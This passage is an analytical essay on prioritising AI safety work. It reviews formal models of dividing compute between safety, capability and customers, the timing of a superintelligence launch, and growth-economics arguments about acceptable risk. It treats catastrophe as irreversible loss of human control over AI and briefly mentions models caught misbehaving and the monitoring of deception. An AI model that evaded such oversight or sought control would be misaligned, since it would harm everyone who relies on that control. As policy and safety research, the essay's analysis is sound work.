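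Dependence also runs the other way, because some safety research needs capable models. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call the two problems together the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can separate some safety work from capability fairly clearly, including incident procedures, access controls, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. They consider alignment research, reliability improvements and scalable oversight (methods that help people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided) closely tied to capability.

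Their division is less clear for interpretability. They say it might enable riskier applications, but elsewhere list interpretability tools among the work that people can credibly separate. Both can be right, depending on whether a team uses its knowledge of a model's inner workings to detect deception or to make the model more efficient.

The Anthropic agents raise the same difficulty. They improve a model's scores on whatever tests people give them, and in this project the tests measured safety. With different tests, much of the same software could search for ways to make models more capable. So a company that builds automated safety researchers early has probably also made progress towards automating capability research. A developer should take this effect into account when deciding what to do first, though it does not make the project a mistake.

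Separable work may instead receive too little funding. Blomquist and colleagues note that a company bears the cost of safety research itself while its competitors share the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. They also expect safety measures to be far harder to add once a system is in use. Joint funding could help with both problems if the partners can work together without strengthening a rival.

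Bucknall and colleagues examine the risks of such cooperation between rival countries. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help one side catch up. It could also expose secrets or let a partner plant a hidden weakness in shared software. Of the four areas they compare, they find cooperation easiest on verification (ways to check claims about a system or data centre) and on shared protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder because they can give a rival useful tools or sensitive knowledge.

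The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. In Brundage's plan, verification and protocols could therefore begin before the partners trust each other. But Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of each area, so the easiest work to share may not be the most valuable.

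### What to do first

Safety research should be done early if it takes years, applies to many possible designs, or has to be ready before people can rely on AI systems to do research. It can wait if it depends on the details of one model, or if agents will soon do it cheaply in a way that people can check. These criteria conflict for the disputed work in the table below.

| Order | Work | Main reason |
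|---|---|---|
| First | Isolation, access controls and activity logs | They protect present models and depend little on a model's design |
| First | Tests for known kinds of bad behaviour | Agents cannot search for a fix without a way to measure success |
| First | Experiments on catching errors in AI-written research | People need the results before they hand research over |
| First | Training researchers and outside testers | It takes years, and they can move to new problems |
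| First | Verification methods and shared protocols | Rivals can develop them together at relatively low risk |
| First | A standard for readable reasoning | It becomes harder to agree on once companies depend on other designs |
| Can wait | Fixes for measurable failures in one model | Agents can find them in hours, and each new model needs its own check |
| Can wait | The final safety evidence for a model | Testers need the finished model |
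| Can wait | Detailed solutions for systems many years away | They may suit the wrong design |
| Disputed | Interpretability | It can improve both oversight and capability |
| Disputed | Scalable oversight | People need it before handing over research, but it needs capable models and may advance them |
| Disputed | Theory of how training affects behaviour in new situations | It may take many successive steps, but later AI could shorten them |
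| Disputed | Automating safety research | The same agents could speed up capability research |

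## How to divide computing power between safety and capability over time

A developer that knows which safety work to do first still has to decide how much compute to give it, when, and which other use of compute to cut. The most direct formal treatment of these questions is a pair of working papers by Gan from late 2026. In one, Gan examines whether the compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research, and in the other, whether a government can limit both danger and delay. Both papers start from proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026.

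### Four options for slowing a frontier company

The AI Futures Project describes four ways in which the US government could slow frontier companies, with example numbers:

1. A pause requires companies to spend all their compute on outside customers.
2. Minimum compute shares reserve 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Capability research gets the remaining 5 percent.
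3. A lag keeps a model out of AI research until nine months after its training.
4. A risk ceiling limits the existential risk that each company may cause to 1 percent a month, as estimated by outside assessors.

The group would use the pause as a stopgap, then introduce either minimum shares or a lag, and eventually a risk ceiling. It considers the ceiling the best option if a government runs it well. A ceiling rewards anything that makes a company less dangerous, such as choosing a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model after staff catch it misbehaving. But it depends on risk estimates, which are harder to audit than compute shares. Companies will press the assessors for lenient estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates against a company it dislikes.

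One percent a month is also a lot of risk. The AI Futures Project contrasts it with the US rule for aircraft, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would together have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months, and a 59 percent chance within 30.

### How the model works

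Gan models a single company during what the AI Futures Project calls takeoff, the period from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The company divides all its compute among capability research (share x), safety research (share s) and customers (share i). Its total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the company does.

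Capability grows at this rate:

pace = φ(F) × √(x × K)

The product x × K is the compute that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, a company needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. The factor φ(F) stands for the help researchers get from the company's own models, and it rises tenfold over the period. In the baseline, a company that halves its research share finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, because growing compute makes up for much of the cut.

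Safety knowledge, S, grows every month by

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)).

When a company gives safety research the usual 5 percent of its compute, half of what it learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it learns something from watching its models in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. If the company raises the share to 20 percent, it learns 1.5 times as fast as usual, and if it gives safety research all of its compute, it learns only 2.74 times as fast.

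Capability and knowledge together determine the monthly hazard of catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state risk per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the pace gives the step risk per month. During a pause the pace is zero, so only state risk remains.

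The last factor, e^(−S), represents the protection from safety knowledge. It equals 1 when the company knows nothing about safety, and it halves each time S rises by 0.69. A month of work at the usual share adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of the hazard in every later month. Doing that work at the start therefore cuts the hazard over the whole period by 8.3 percent, while doing it in the final days cuts the total very little because most of the hazard has already passed.

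### Where the baseline numbers come from

At full speed, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. It reaches the end of the capability range after 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. Because better models and more compute both speed up research, the company covers the upper half of the range in the last three months, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in those months.

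The compute shares are assumptions, and the 18 months and 75 percent are figures the AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example" while describing itself as highly uncertain. Other estimates are much lower. Gan mentions the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

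The most important input is how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured yet. Gan infers it from another of the AI Futures Project's example figures, that a regime based on risk assessments could cut the probability from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan's model treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual 5 percent and no growth in compute. The monthly rate that fits is 0.086, which over 12 months adds 1.03 to S and multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. Total hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49, waiting adds 0.02, and the resulting 0.51 gives the required 40 percent.

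The central number is therefore one economist's interpretation of one group's guess. It implies that a year of ordinary safety work, using 5% of the company's compute, removes nearly two thirds of all later danger. If that is too optimistic, every policy in the model would be less effective than estimated.

Both papers are also by a single author, who discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and wrote the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output. The main results follow from fairly short calculations that a reader can repeat, so the inputs are a bigger worry than the algebra.

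### Taking the compute from customers

If the extra safety compute comes from the share used to serve customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent and every level of capability arrives on its original date. Gan limits customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

| Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
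|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout (full speed) | 75 percent |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7 percent |
| 25.8 percent until about month 12, then 5 percent | 52.1 percent |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5 percent by about month 15 | 51.0 percent |

Customers lose the same amount under all three safer schedules, but safety work is more effective when it is done early. A company that gives safety 25.8 percent of its computing power learns 1.64 times as fast as usual. After 12 months, when 88 percent of the total hazard is still to come, it has an extra 0.66 of knowledge, which nearly halves all later hazard. If the full-speed probability is 25 percent, the stepwise schedule removes about half of the total hazard and lowers the probability to 14 percent.

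Early safety work does better here mainly because it takes less value away from customers. Three quarters of the danger still lies ahead at month 15, so new knowledge is worth only a quarter less then than at the start. But by then the company has almost six times as much compute and a better model, and under Gan's formula a percentage point of compute is worth about four times as much to customers. If the value of services to customers grew more slowly, the advantage of starting early would shrink.

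The two-stage schedule keeps safety's share of computing power high for two thirds of the period, because the company has gained only 30 percent of the capability range by month 12. The company has to finish the heavy safety work before progress accelerates, and it may not know when that will be. If progress accelerates three months sooner than the company expects, it may still be building up its knowledge when most of the danger arrives.

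### When capability research should pay

The company can also take compute for safety from capability research. Each percentage point moved delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level. In the baseline, a point taken from capability research therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers, even after Gan counts the longer exposure to state risk.

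Whether it is better to take computing power from capability research or from customers depends on how many of the research chips customers can use once that research ends. Its end frees half of the company's chips. If customers can use them all, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, so they lose a lot of service for every month of delay. Taking a percentage point of computing power from capability research then loses them 68 percent more service than taking it from them directly, so customers are the better source. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, taking the point from capability research loses them 6 percent less service, and capability research should give up computing power too.

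The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the period ends. Gan cites a registration statement in which Anthropic describes its compute as one interchangeable pool but warns that some of its infrastructure may not suit its later needs. The customer share might therefore be anywhere from 45 to 95 percent. That range includes the break-even point, so the answer is uncertain even in the baseline.

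The threshold is also very sensitive to the assumptions. If capability research at full speed takes 65 percent of compute instead of 50, the threshold rises to 97 percent. Customers could never receive that much, so extra safety compute should always come from capability research. The developer that spends at least 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers may be in that position, although that figure includes free users and some safety work. Gan concludes that, on those accounts, extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research.

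How much customers value additional service matters even more. The model assumes that four times the service is worth twice as much. The threshold would be 240 percent if it were worth only about 1.4 times as much, and 43 percent if it were worth 2.8 times as much. Gan notes that customers' short-run response to prices suggests rapidly diminishing value, which again favours taking compute from capability research.

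A larger sacrifice also strengthens the case for taking computing power from capability research. Once customers have given up 30 percent of their services for the period, taking more from research does less harm than taking more from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. At a budget of 69 percent, front-loading safety with computing power taken only from customers leaves a 30 percent probability of catastrophe. If the company also cuts capability research, the probability falls to 21 percent, and no milestone arrives more than 2.8 months late. Leaving capability research untouched therefore makes sense only for a company that does little research, or that has to keep its customers' loss small and can hand over its chips quickly afterwards.

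### Learning first and developing later

Gan's other paper studies a government that makes two promises. The first caps the monthly hazard at 0.0492 for all companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each for three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The question is whether a company can learn enough in time to keep both promises.

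Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing the risk 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings (log₂ 57). If all compute goes to safety, S grows by 0.236 a month (0.086 × 2.74), and each halving takes 2.9 months. The company therefore needs about 17 months, and it has 30 (the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12).

The margin is smaller than it seems, because no company could achieve the 17-month minimum: one that puts everything into safety never builds the final model. The minimum also assumes the fitted productivity of safety research. If actual productivity is less than 57 percent of that, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no schedule can keep both promises.

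Gan then describes a schedule that comes fairly close to the minimum, called learn-then-replay. It is the purest form of putting foundations first:

1. For 12 months, the company gives all its compute to safety research. It doesn't improve its model or serve any customers.
2. Meanwhile its stock of compute quadruples. The research that would have taken half of its compute at the start now takes only an eighth.
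3. The company then follows its original development path exactly a year late, with 12.5 percent of its compute for capability research and 87.5 percent for safety.

This schedule satisfies both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. At 69 percent, the first year adds 1.96 to S and the next 18 months add 2.78. The total of 4.74 reduces the hazard 114-fold, which is twice 57 because a company that is still advancing carries step risk as well as state risk. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is then 8 percent, compared with 2 percent at the fitted productivity and 75 percent in the baseline at full speed.

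More than half of the knowledge comes after the initial year, so a year of foundations is not enough by itself. If the company goes back to allocating its usual 5 percent to safety once development resumes, it exceeds the ceiling even at the fitted productivity, with a 9 percent probability of catastrophe. In this model, the company must also keep allocating a large share of its computing power to safety while it scales, instead of treating safety as a stage to complete first.

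Under this schedule, customers lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years. The loss is this small because compute grows so fast that the later years make up most of the total. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all of the value from the first two years. The index of services also leaves out people who might die while waiting for better medicine, but Bostrom's timing model includes them. If the original path takes 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss rises to 43 percent.

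A bigger practical problem is paying for the chips. The company's compute grows 32-fold over 30 months while it has no revenue from customers. Gan assumes this growth and lists the assumption among the model's limitations. A government might fund it, but a private company that shut off all its customers could hardly keep expanding at the usual rate. Without that growth, it could not resume development with so small a share of its compute.

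A milder schedule avoids some of this. The company learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, although they still lose about half of those in the first two years. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at the fitted productivity of safety research, but the hazard exceeds the ceiling if that productivity is any lower.

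Learn-then-replay is also stricter than Brundage's plan. Partners in that plan would keep their customers and revenue, but they would not get a year in which the models they are protecting stay the same.

### If early research is weaker or its results fade

Learn-then-replay depends mainly on the assumption that what a company learns from its first model protects people from much stronger ones. The evidence so far is mixed, since some training methods have carried over to larger models better than monitoring written reasoning has.

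Gan tests two ways early research might be worth less. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, because stronger models make better subjects and assistants. In the other, half of the knowledge loses its value as capability rises from 0 to 1. In both tests, compute from capability research goes to safety during a 12-month pause, and then the original path resumes. All versions start from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed.

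| Safety research | Reduction if the pause starts at once | Best month to start | Reduction at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, all knowledge lasts | 60.2 points | 0 | 60.2 points |
| Productivity triples, all knowledge lasts | 59.8 points | 0 | 59.8 points |
| Constant productivity, half of it fades | 44.4 points | 2.1 | 44.4 points |
| Productivity triples, half of it fades | 44.8 points | 9.2 | 47.9 points |

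Waiting helps noticeably only when both productivity rises and knowledge fades, and even then the gain is about three points. Fading takes away 12 to 16 points whatever the start date. A developer should therefore worry less about exactly when to pause than about whether the results will last.

These figures understate how hard it is to keep the ceiling. If half the knowledge fades and productivity stays constant, learn-then-replay fails in the model's baseline, because it requires safety research to be 7 percent more productive than the fitted value. If half the knowledge fades and productivity triples, no 12-month pause followed by the usual safety share can keep the ceiling. A company that paused immediately would have to keep learning for 35.5 months.

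Safety research might also achieve very little. In the allocation model, if its productivity falls below about 16 percent of the fitted value, slowing capability research does more harm by prolonging exposure than good by allowing extra learning. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum compute shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag raises it by 16.8.

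A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the probability by 4.7 points in that case, because compute keeps growing while the company waits, and the company then passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. Gan cautions that this result depends on step risk rising only in proportion to speed. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several months, the unused compute is an overhang, and the pause could raise the probability instead.

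The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the company reaches the end of the capability range, for instance because an AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. When Gan lets the danger continue past that point, the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent with a constant safety share paid for by customers. The 51 percent and 8 percent results therefore describe the chance of getting through one period safely and exclude any later danger from the AI.

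A company may not need to know all of this to choose a sensible division of compute. In ten versions of the safety technology, Gan finds that the best constant division chosen in advance comes within 0.15 points of the best one chosen with full knowledge, at the budget of 11.5 percent. The final risk varies greatly between the versions, but the recommended shares hardly change. The main exception is safety research that also advances capability, where the gap reaches 5.9 points. Such research brings progress sooner and customers lose less, so a company that knew this in advance could do more safety work.

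### What a year of delay buys under each option

Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's options directly by adjusting each one until it delays some level of capability by a full year. The ten versions in the table vary how productive safety research is, how well it lasts, whether it also advances capability and whether danger continues afterwards.

| Option | Reduction in the baseline | Range over ten versions |
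|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 58.6 points | 15 to 71 |
| Pause with freed compute going to safety | 54.8 points | 21 to 68 |
| Pause with all compute going to customers | 12.3 points | 6 to 17 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 10.5 points | −24 to 74 |
| Lag on models used for research | 6.8 points | −12 to 36 |

In the baseline, a pause achieves more than four times as much if the freed compute goes to safety than if it all goes to customers. The AI Futures Project chose the customer option because it is simpler: a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. On these numbers, finding a way to distinguish them would be worth considerable effort.

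The poor result for the risk ceiling is more surprising, since the AI Futures Project considers a ceiling the best option. In Gan's simulation, the company goes at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling in month 13, then slows just enough to stay there, so it spends many months close to the limit with a dangerous model. A monthly limit does little to prevent this, and a company that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would reach a 77 percent probability of catastrophe.

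The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late. It argues that constant compute shares gain time mainly when capability is low, and that later the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. This disagreement depends largely on how productive safety research becomes. If productivity triples as capability rises, the ceiling lowers the probability by 65 percentage points, slightly more than minimum shares do. If productivity stays constant at half the fitted value, the ceiling raises the probability by 21 percentage points.

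A late slowdown is therefore a bet that AI systems will make safety research much more productive. Anthropic's automated researchers provide some evidence of this for measurable failures, but much less for the judgements behind a safety case. Until there is better evidence, minimum shares look like the safer choice because they lower the risk in all ten versions.

Security is also a reason to slow earlier, as the AI Futures Project concedes, because a poorly defended company then has less for competitors to steal or distil. Gan's model leaves out this benefit because it doesn't include theft or allocate any computing power to security.

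A ceiling can also be combined with an early start. Learn-then-replay has the same ceiling as the simulated company that slows down late, but at the fitted productivity its probability of catastrophe is 2 percent, compared with about 65 percent for the late slowdown. A regulator that imposed only a ceiling would let the company choose between these approaches, and a company under commercial pressure would probably slow down as late as it could. Also requiring a minimum safety share from the beginning would prevent that.

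The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government test a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 percent now. Auditors would start at the low end, where little is lost if companies use all of that share for capability research, and raise it once published results showed real progress on safety. They could also begin to measure how much extra safety compute achieves, provided they tested whether each result still worked on the next model.

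## What waiting costs

Gan measures the harm from delay mainly by the services that customers lose. If advanced AI could cure diseases, more people would also die because of the delay. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. A developer whose system could prevent most of these deaths would have to weigh the people who would die during an extra year of safety work against everyone an unsafe system might kill.

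Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the fullest case for counting these deaths against delay. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient who may die during a risky operation but will certainly die without one, and prefers this comparison to some critics' analogy of Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for separate work.

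### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

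(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

At a 96 percent risk of death, nearly all the expected years in this average come from a 1-in-25 chance of living for many centuries. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. When a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to the 97 percent figure, Bostrom replied that it is only the highest risk at which a launch would still raise life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading.

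### How long to wait for a safer launch

A developer can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year until launch, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The table shows which delay gives people alive today the longest average life.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
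|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1 percent | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10 percent | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's published table lists 14.3 years where this one lists 31.4. A reader pointed out that 14.3 must be a mistake, and Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.

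Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, which changes the delays but leaves most of them fairly short. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if people also care less about adding a decade to a very long life than to a short one. In that last version, a launch at the best time still carries a 21 percent risk of killing everyone.

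A simplified version of the model shows where these delays come from. It ignores the value of the years people live before the launch and treats surviving a launch as a prize of fixed size. The risk starts at p₀ and falls to p₀ × e^(−kt) after t years, where k is the speed of safety progress, and a fraction m of people die each year. The chance that someone alive today both reaches the launch and survives it is

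e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀ × e^(−kt)).

This chance is highest when the risk has fallen to m / (m + k). If the risk is already below that level, waiting only adds deaths. The results below are for a starting risk of 20 percent and yearly mortality of 2.5 percent.

| k | Fall in risk each year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 percent | Any below 33 percent | None | 80 percent |
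| 0.2 | 18 percent | 11 percent | 2.9 years | 83 percent |
| 0.3 | 26 percent | 7.7 percent | 3.2 years | 85 percent |
| 2 | 86 percent | 1.2 percent | 1.4 years | 95 percent |

The wait is longest when research lowers the risk at a moderate speed. When k is 0.05, a year of research lowers the risk from 20 to 19 percent, which saves about one person in a hundred, while 2.5 in a hundred die during that year. When k is 2, the risk falls below 3 percent within a year, so further waiting soon gains little. At speeds in between, a year of research lowers the risk enough to justify the deaths during that year, and enough risk remains to make another year of research worthwhile. Waiting becomes worthwhile when k passes 0.1, and the longest wait is 3.2 years, at a k of about 0.3.

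Bostrom credits the underlying condition to Binder (2021), who weighed the risk that accumulates while waiting (state risk) against the one-time risk of launching (step risk). Under this condition, a developer should wait as long as further delay raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than background dangers lower the chance of being alive to benefit.

For example, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from an existential risk of 50 percent and estimates, with great uncertainty, that alignment research lowers it by about one percentage point a year. The chance of a safe launch rises from 50 to 51 percent in the first year, a proportional gain of 2 percent. That is less than Bostrom's mortality rate of 2.5 percent, so people alive today would do best to launch immediately, even with only a 50 percent chance of surviving.

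With the same starting risk, other estimates of safety progress give very different waits. Bostrom assumes progress of 5 or 10 percent a year before the system exists, and the simplified formula then gives a best wait of eight or nine years. At Gan's baseline rate of nearly two thirds a year, the best wait would be about three years. The result depends more on this unmeasured rate than on most of Bostrom's refinements.

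### Whose deaths count

A death rate of 2.5 percent a year is much too high for the next few years. Bostrom chose it because a constant rate of 1 in 40 gives people an average of 40 more years to live. But people mostly die when they are old, and the current 62 million deaths a year are only about 0.8 percent of the world's population. The next table repeats the simplified calculation for several death rates, with a starting risk of 20 percent.

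| Yearly danger of waiting | Wait if k = 0.05 | Wait if k = 0.2 | Wait if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent: a person with about ten years to live | None | None | 0.7 years |
| 2.5 percent: Bostrom's constant rate | None | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.8 percent: the world's present death rate | 7.4 years | 8.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.1 percent: an invented yearly risk of human extinction from other causes | 46 years | 18 years | 3.0 years |

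If we use the present death rate of 0.8 percent, slow safety progress justifies waiting more than seven years instead of not waiting at all. That rate is a fair guide only for about the first decade, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Still, this one change considerably weakens the case for haste, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

The top row shows why people would disagree about the date. Old and seriously ill people cannot wait long for a safer launch, and people whose lives are bad have less to lose. Bostrom concludes that if we give extra weight to the worst off, we should launch earlier. He answers the objection that a 70-year-old has already had a full life by arguing that illness and loneliness often make old age unattractive, and that superintelligence might end both. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over,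 in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The bottom row is for someone who cares only whether humanity survives. To that person, a year's delay matters very little, because the deaths during that year would not end humanity, whereas a failed launch would. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from this impersonal perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

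In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom valued lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point at no less than 100 million lives, which is more than the number of people who die in a year and a half. On that view, a delay of that length would be justified if it reduced the risk by even this amount. But his 2026 tables, which leave out future people, often favour launching at once.

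Many people probably hold a position between these two. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch fell from about 19 to about 6 percent. Every delay in the table above grew by at least four years. A fairly small concern for future people therefore overturns most of the advice to launch quickly.

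### Faster safety progress once the system exists

So far, safety research has progressed at the same rate before and after developers have a system they could launch. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system, adjust it and use it to help with their work. He therefore divides the time after that point into four periods:

1. For 0.3 years, safety research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year.
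2. For the next year, the rate is 25 percent.
3. For five years after that, it is 5 or 10 percent, about the same as before AGI.
4. From then on, it is 2 percent.

The first two periods remove about 48 percent of the risk in 1.3 years. Researchers would need more than 12 years to do the same at the early rate of 5 percent a year, which is why Bostrom wants the pause to come late. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and early research reduces risk at that rate. The best pause after AGI arrives is then about nine months if the risk today is 20 percent. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the launch still carries a risk of about 20 percent.

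Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the time before AGI. In the same scenario, with a risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to skip the five years before AGI and launch after a pause of 1.3 years. Developers can't skip those years, but the result implies that any speedup would help. At a risk of 80 percent, speeding up no longer helps.

These pause lengths largely follow from the assumed schedule. Many are exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points when Bostrom assumes safety progress slows. If fast progress lasted three years, the recommended pause would probably be longer. Anthropic's automated researchers provide some evidence for a burst of progress, but only on measurable failures. A new system may also be harder to study than its predecessor, as Astra was.

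### Letting test results set the date

A developer may not know how dangerous its system is, so Bostrom adds safety tests to his model. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, the developer runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80 percent risk passes one test in five. Systems with 10 and 20 percent risks pass nine and eight times out of ten, so the test is much worse at telling those two apart.

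In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing moves the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI arrives and lowers the average risk from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years after AGI and raises the risk slightly. Testing improves the outcome in both scenarios by Bostrom's measure, because a developer that tests can release safer systems early and hold back dangerous ones. The benefits are small in his model, partly because he assumes infrequent and rather insensitive tests.

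A pause of fixed length cannot allow for this distinction, so Bostrom recommends deciding in advance which test results would justify a launch instead of setting a launch date. He adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board is one way to arrange this.

### What economists' growth models add

Some economists have modelled the same choice, assuming that AI mainly makes people richer. Bostrom summarises Jones (2016) as arguing that safety is a luxury good, because extra spending benefits people less as they grow richer, while additional years of life remain valuable. A rich society may therefore do best to restrain growth or direct innovation towards saving lives.

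The economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2024. In slides presenting his results, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people would accept a risk of 33 percent. If γ is 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and the acceptable risk is 2 percent or less. But if AI also halves death rates, even people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 percent.

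*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when γ is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little risk of extinction, no matter how much AI speeds up growth. Bostrom's case for haste therefore depends mainly on AI extending people's lives. If a developer's system would make people richer without making them live longer, a moderately cautious person has little reason to accept a serious risk to get it sooner.

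Spending money on safety does not have to delay AI development. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk. Jones estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In his full model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even when future generations are given no weight.

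Other growth models include dangers that already exist. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. Faster growth then raises the danger at first but improves the chances of long-term survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this happens because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes willing to sacrifice more for safety sooner. In a December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate which minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

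These results concern the overall speed of technology, and the 2024 version covers only acceleration that is equal across sectors. They give little support to speeding up AI capability while safety research stays at its old pace. They are a better argument against stopping everything, since existing dangers continue during a halt.

They also assume that a richer society will choose more safety. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objects that fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich a country is. This objection fits frontier AI quite well, because wealthy AI companies already cite competition as a reason to move fast. Another commenter warns against drawing strong conclusions from a simple model.

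### What critics dispute

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to Bostrom's counting only people who are alive today. He admits that Bostrom states this restriction openly, but regards it as a way for Bostrom to disown reckless conclusions after publishing them. Häggström cares about future generations, and he thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life at even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, since a developer would be choosing for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses a risky operation for herself.

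In response to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to remain understandable, and that a count of healthy life-years doesn't capture any of this. Another reader argued that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

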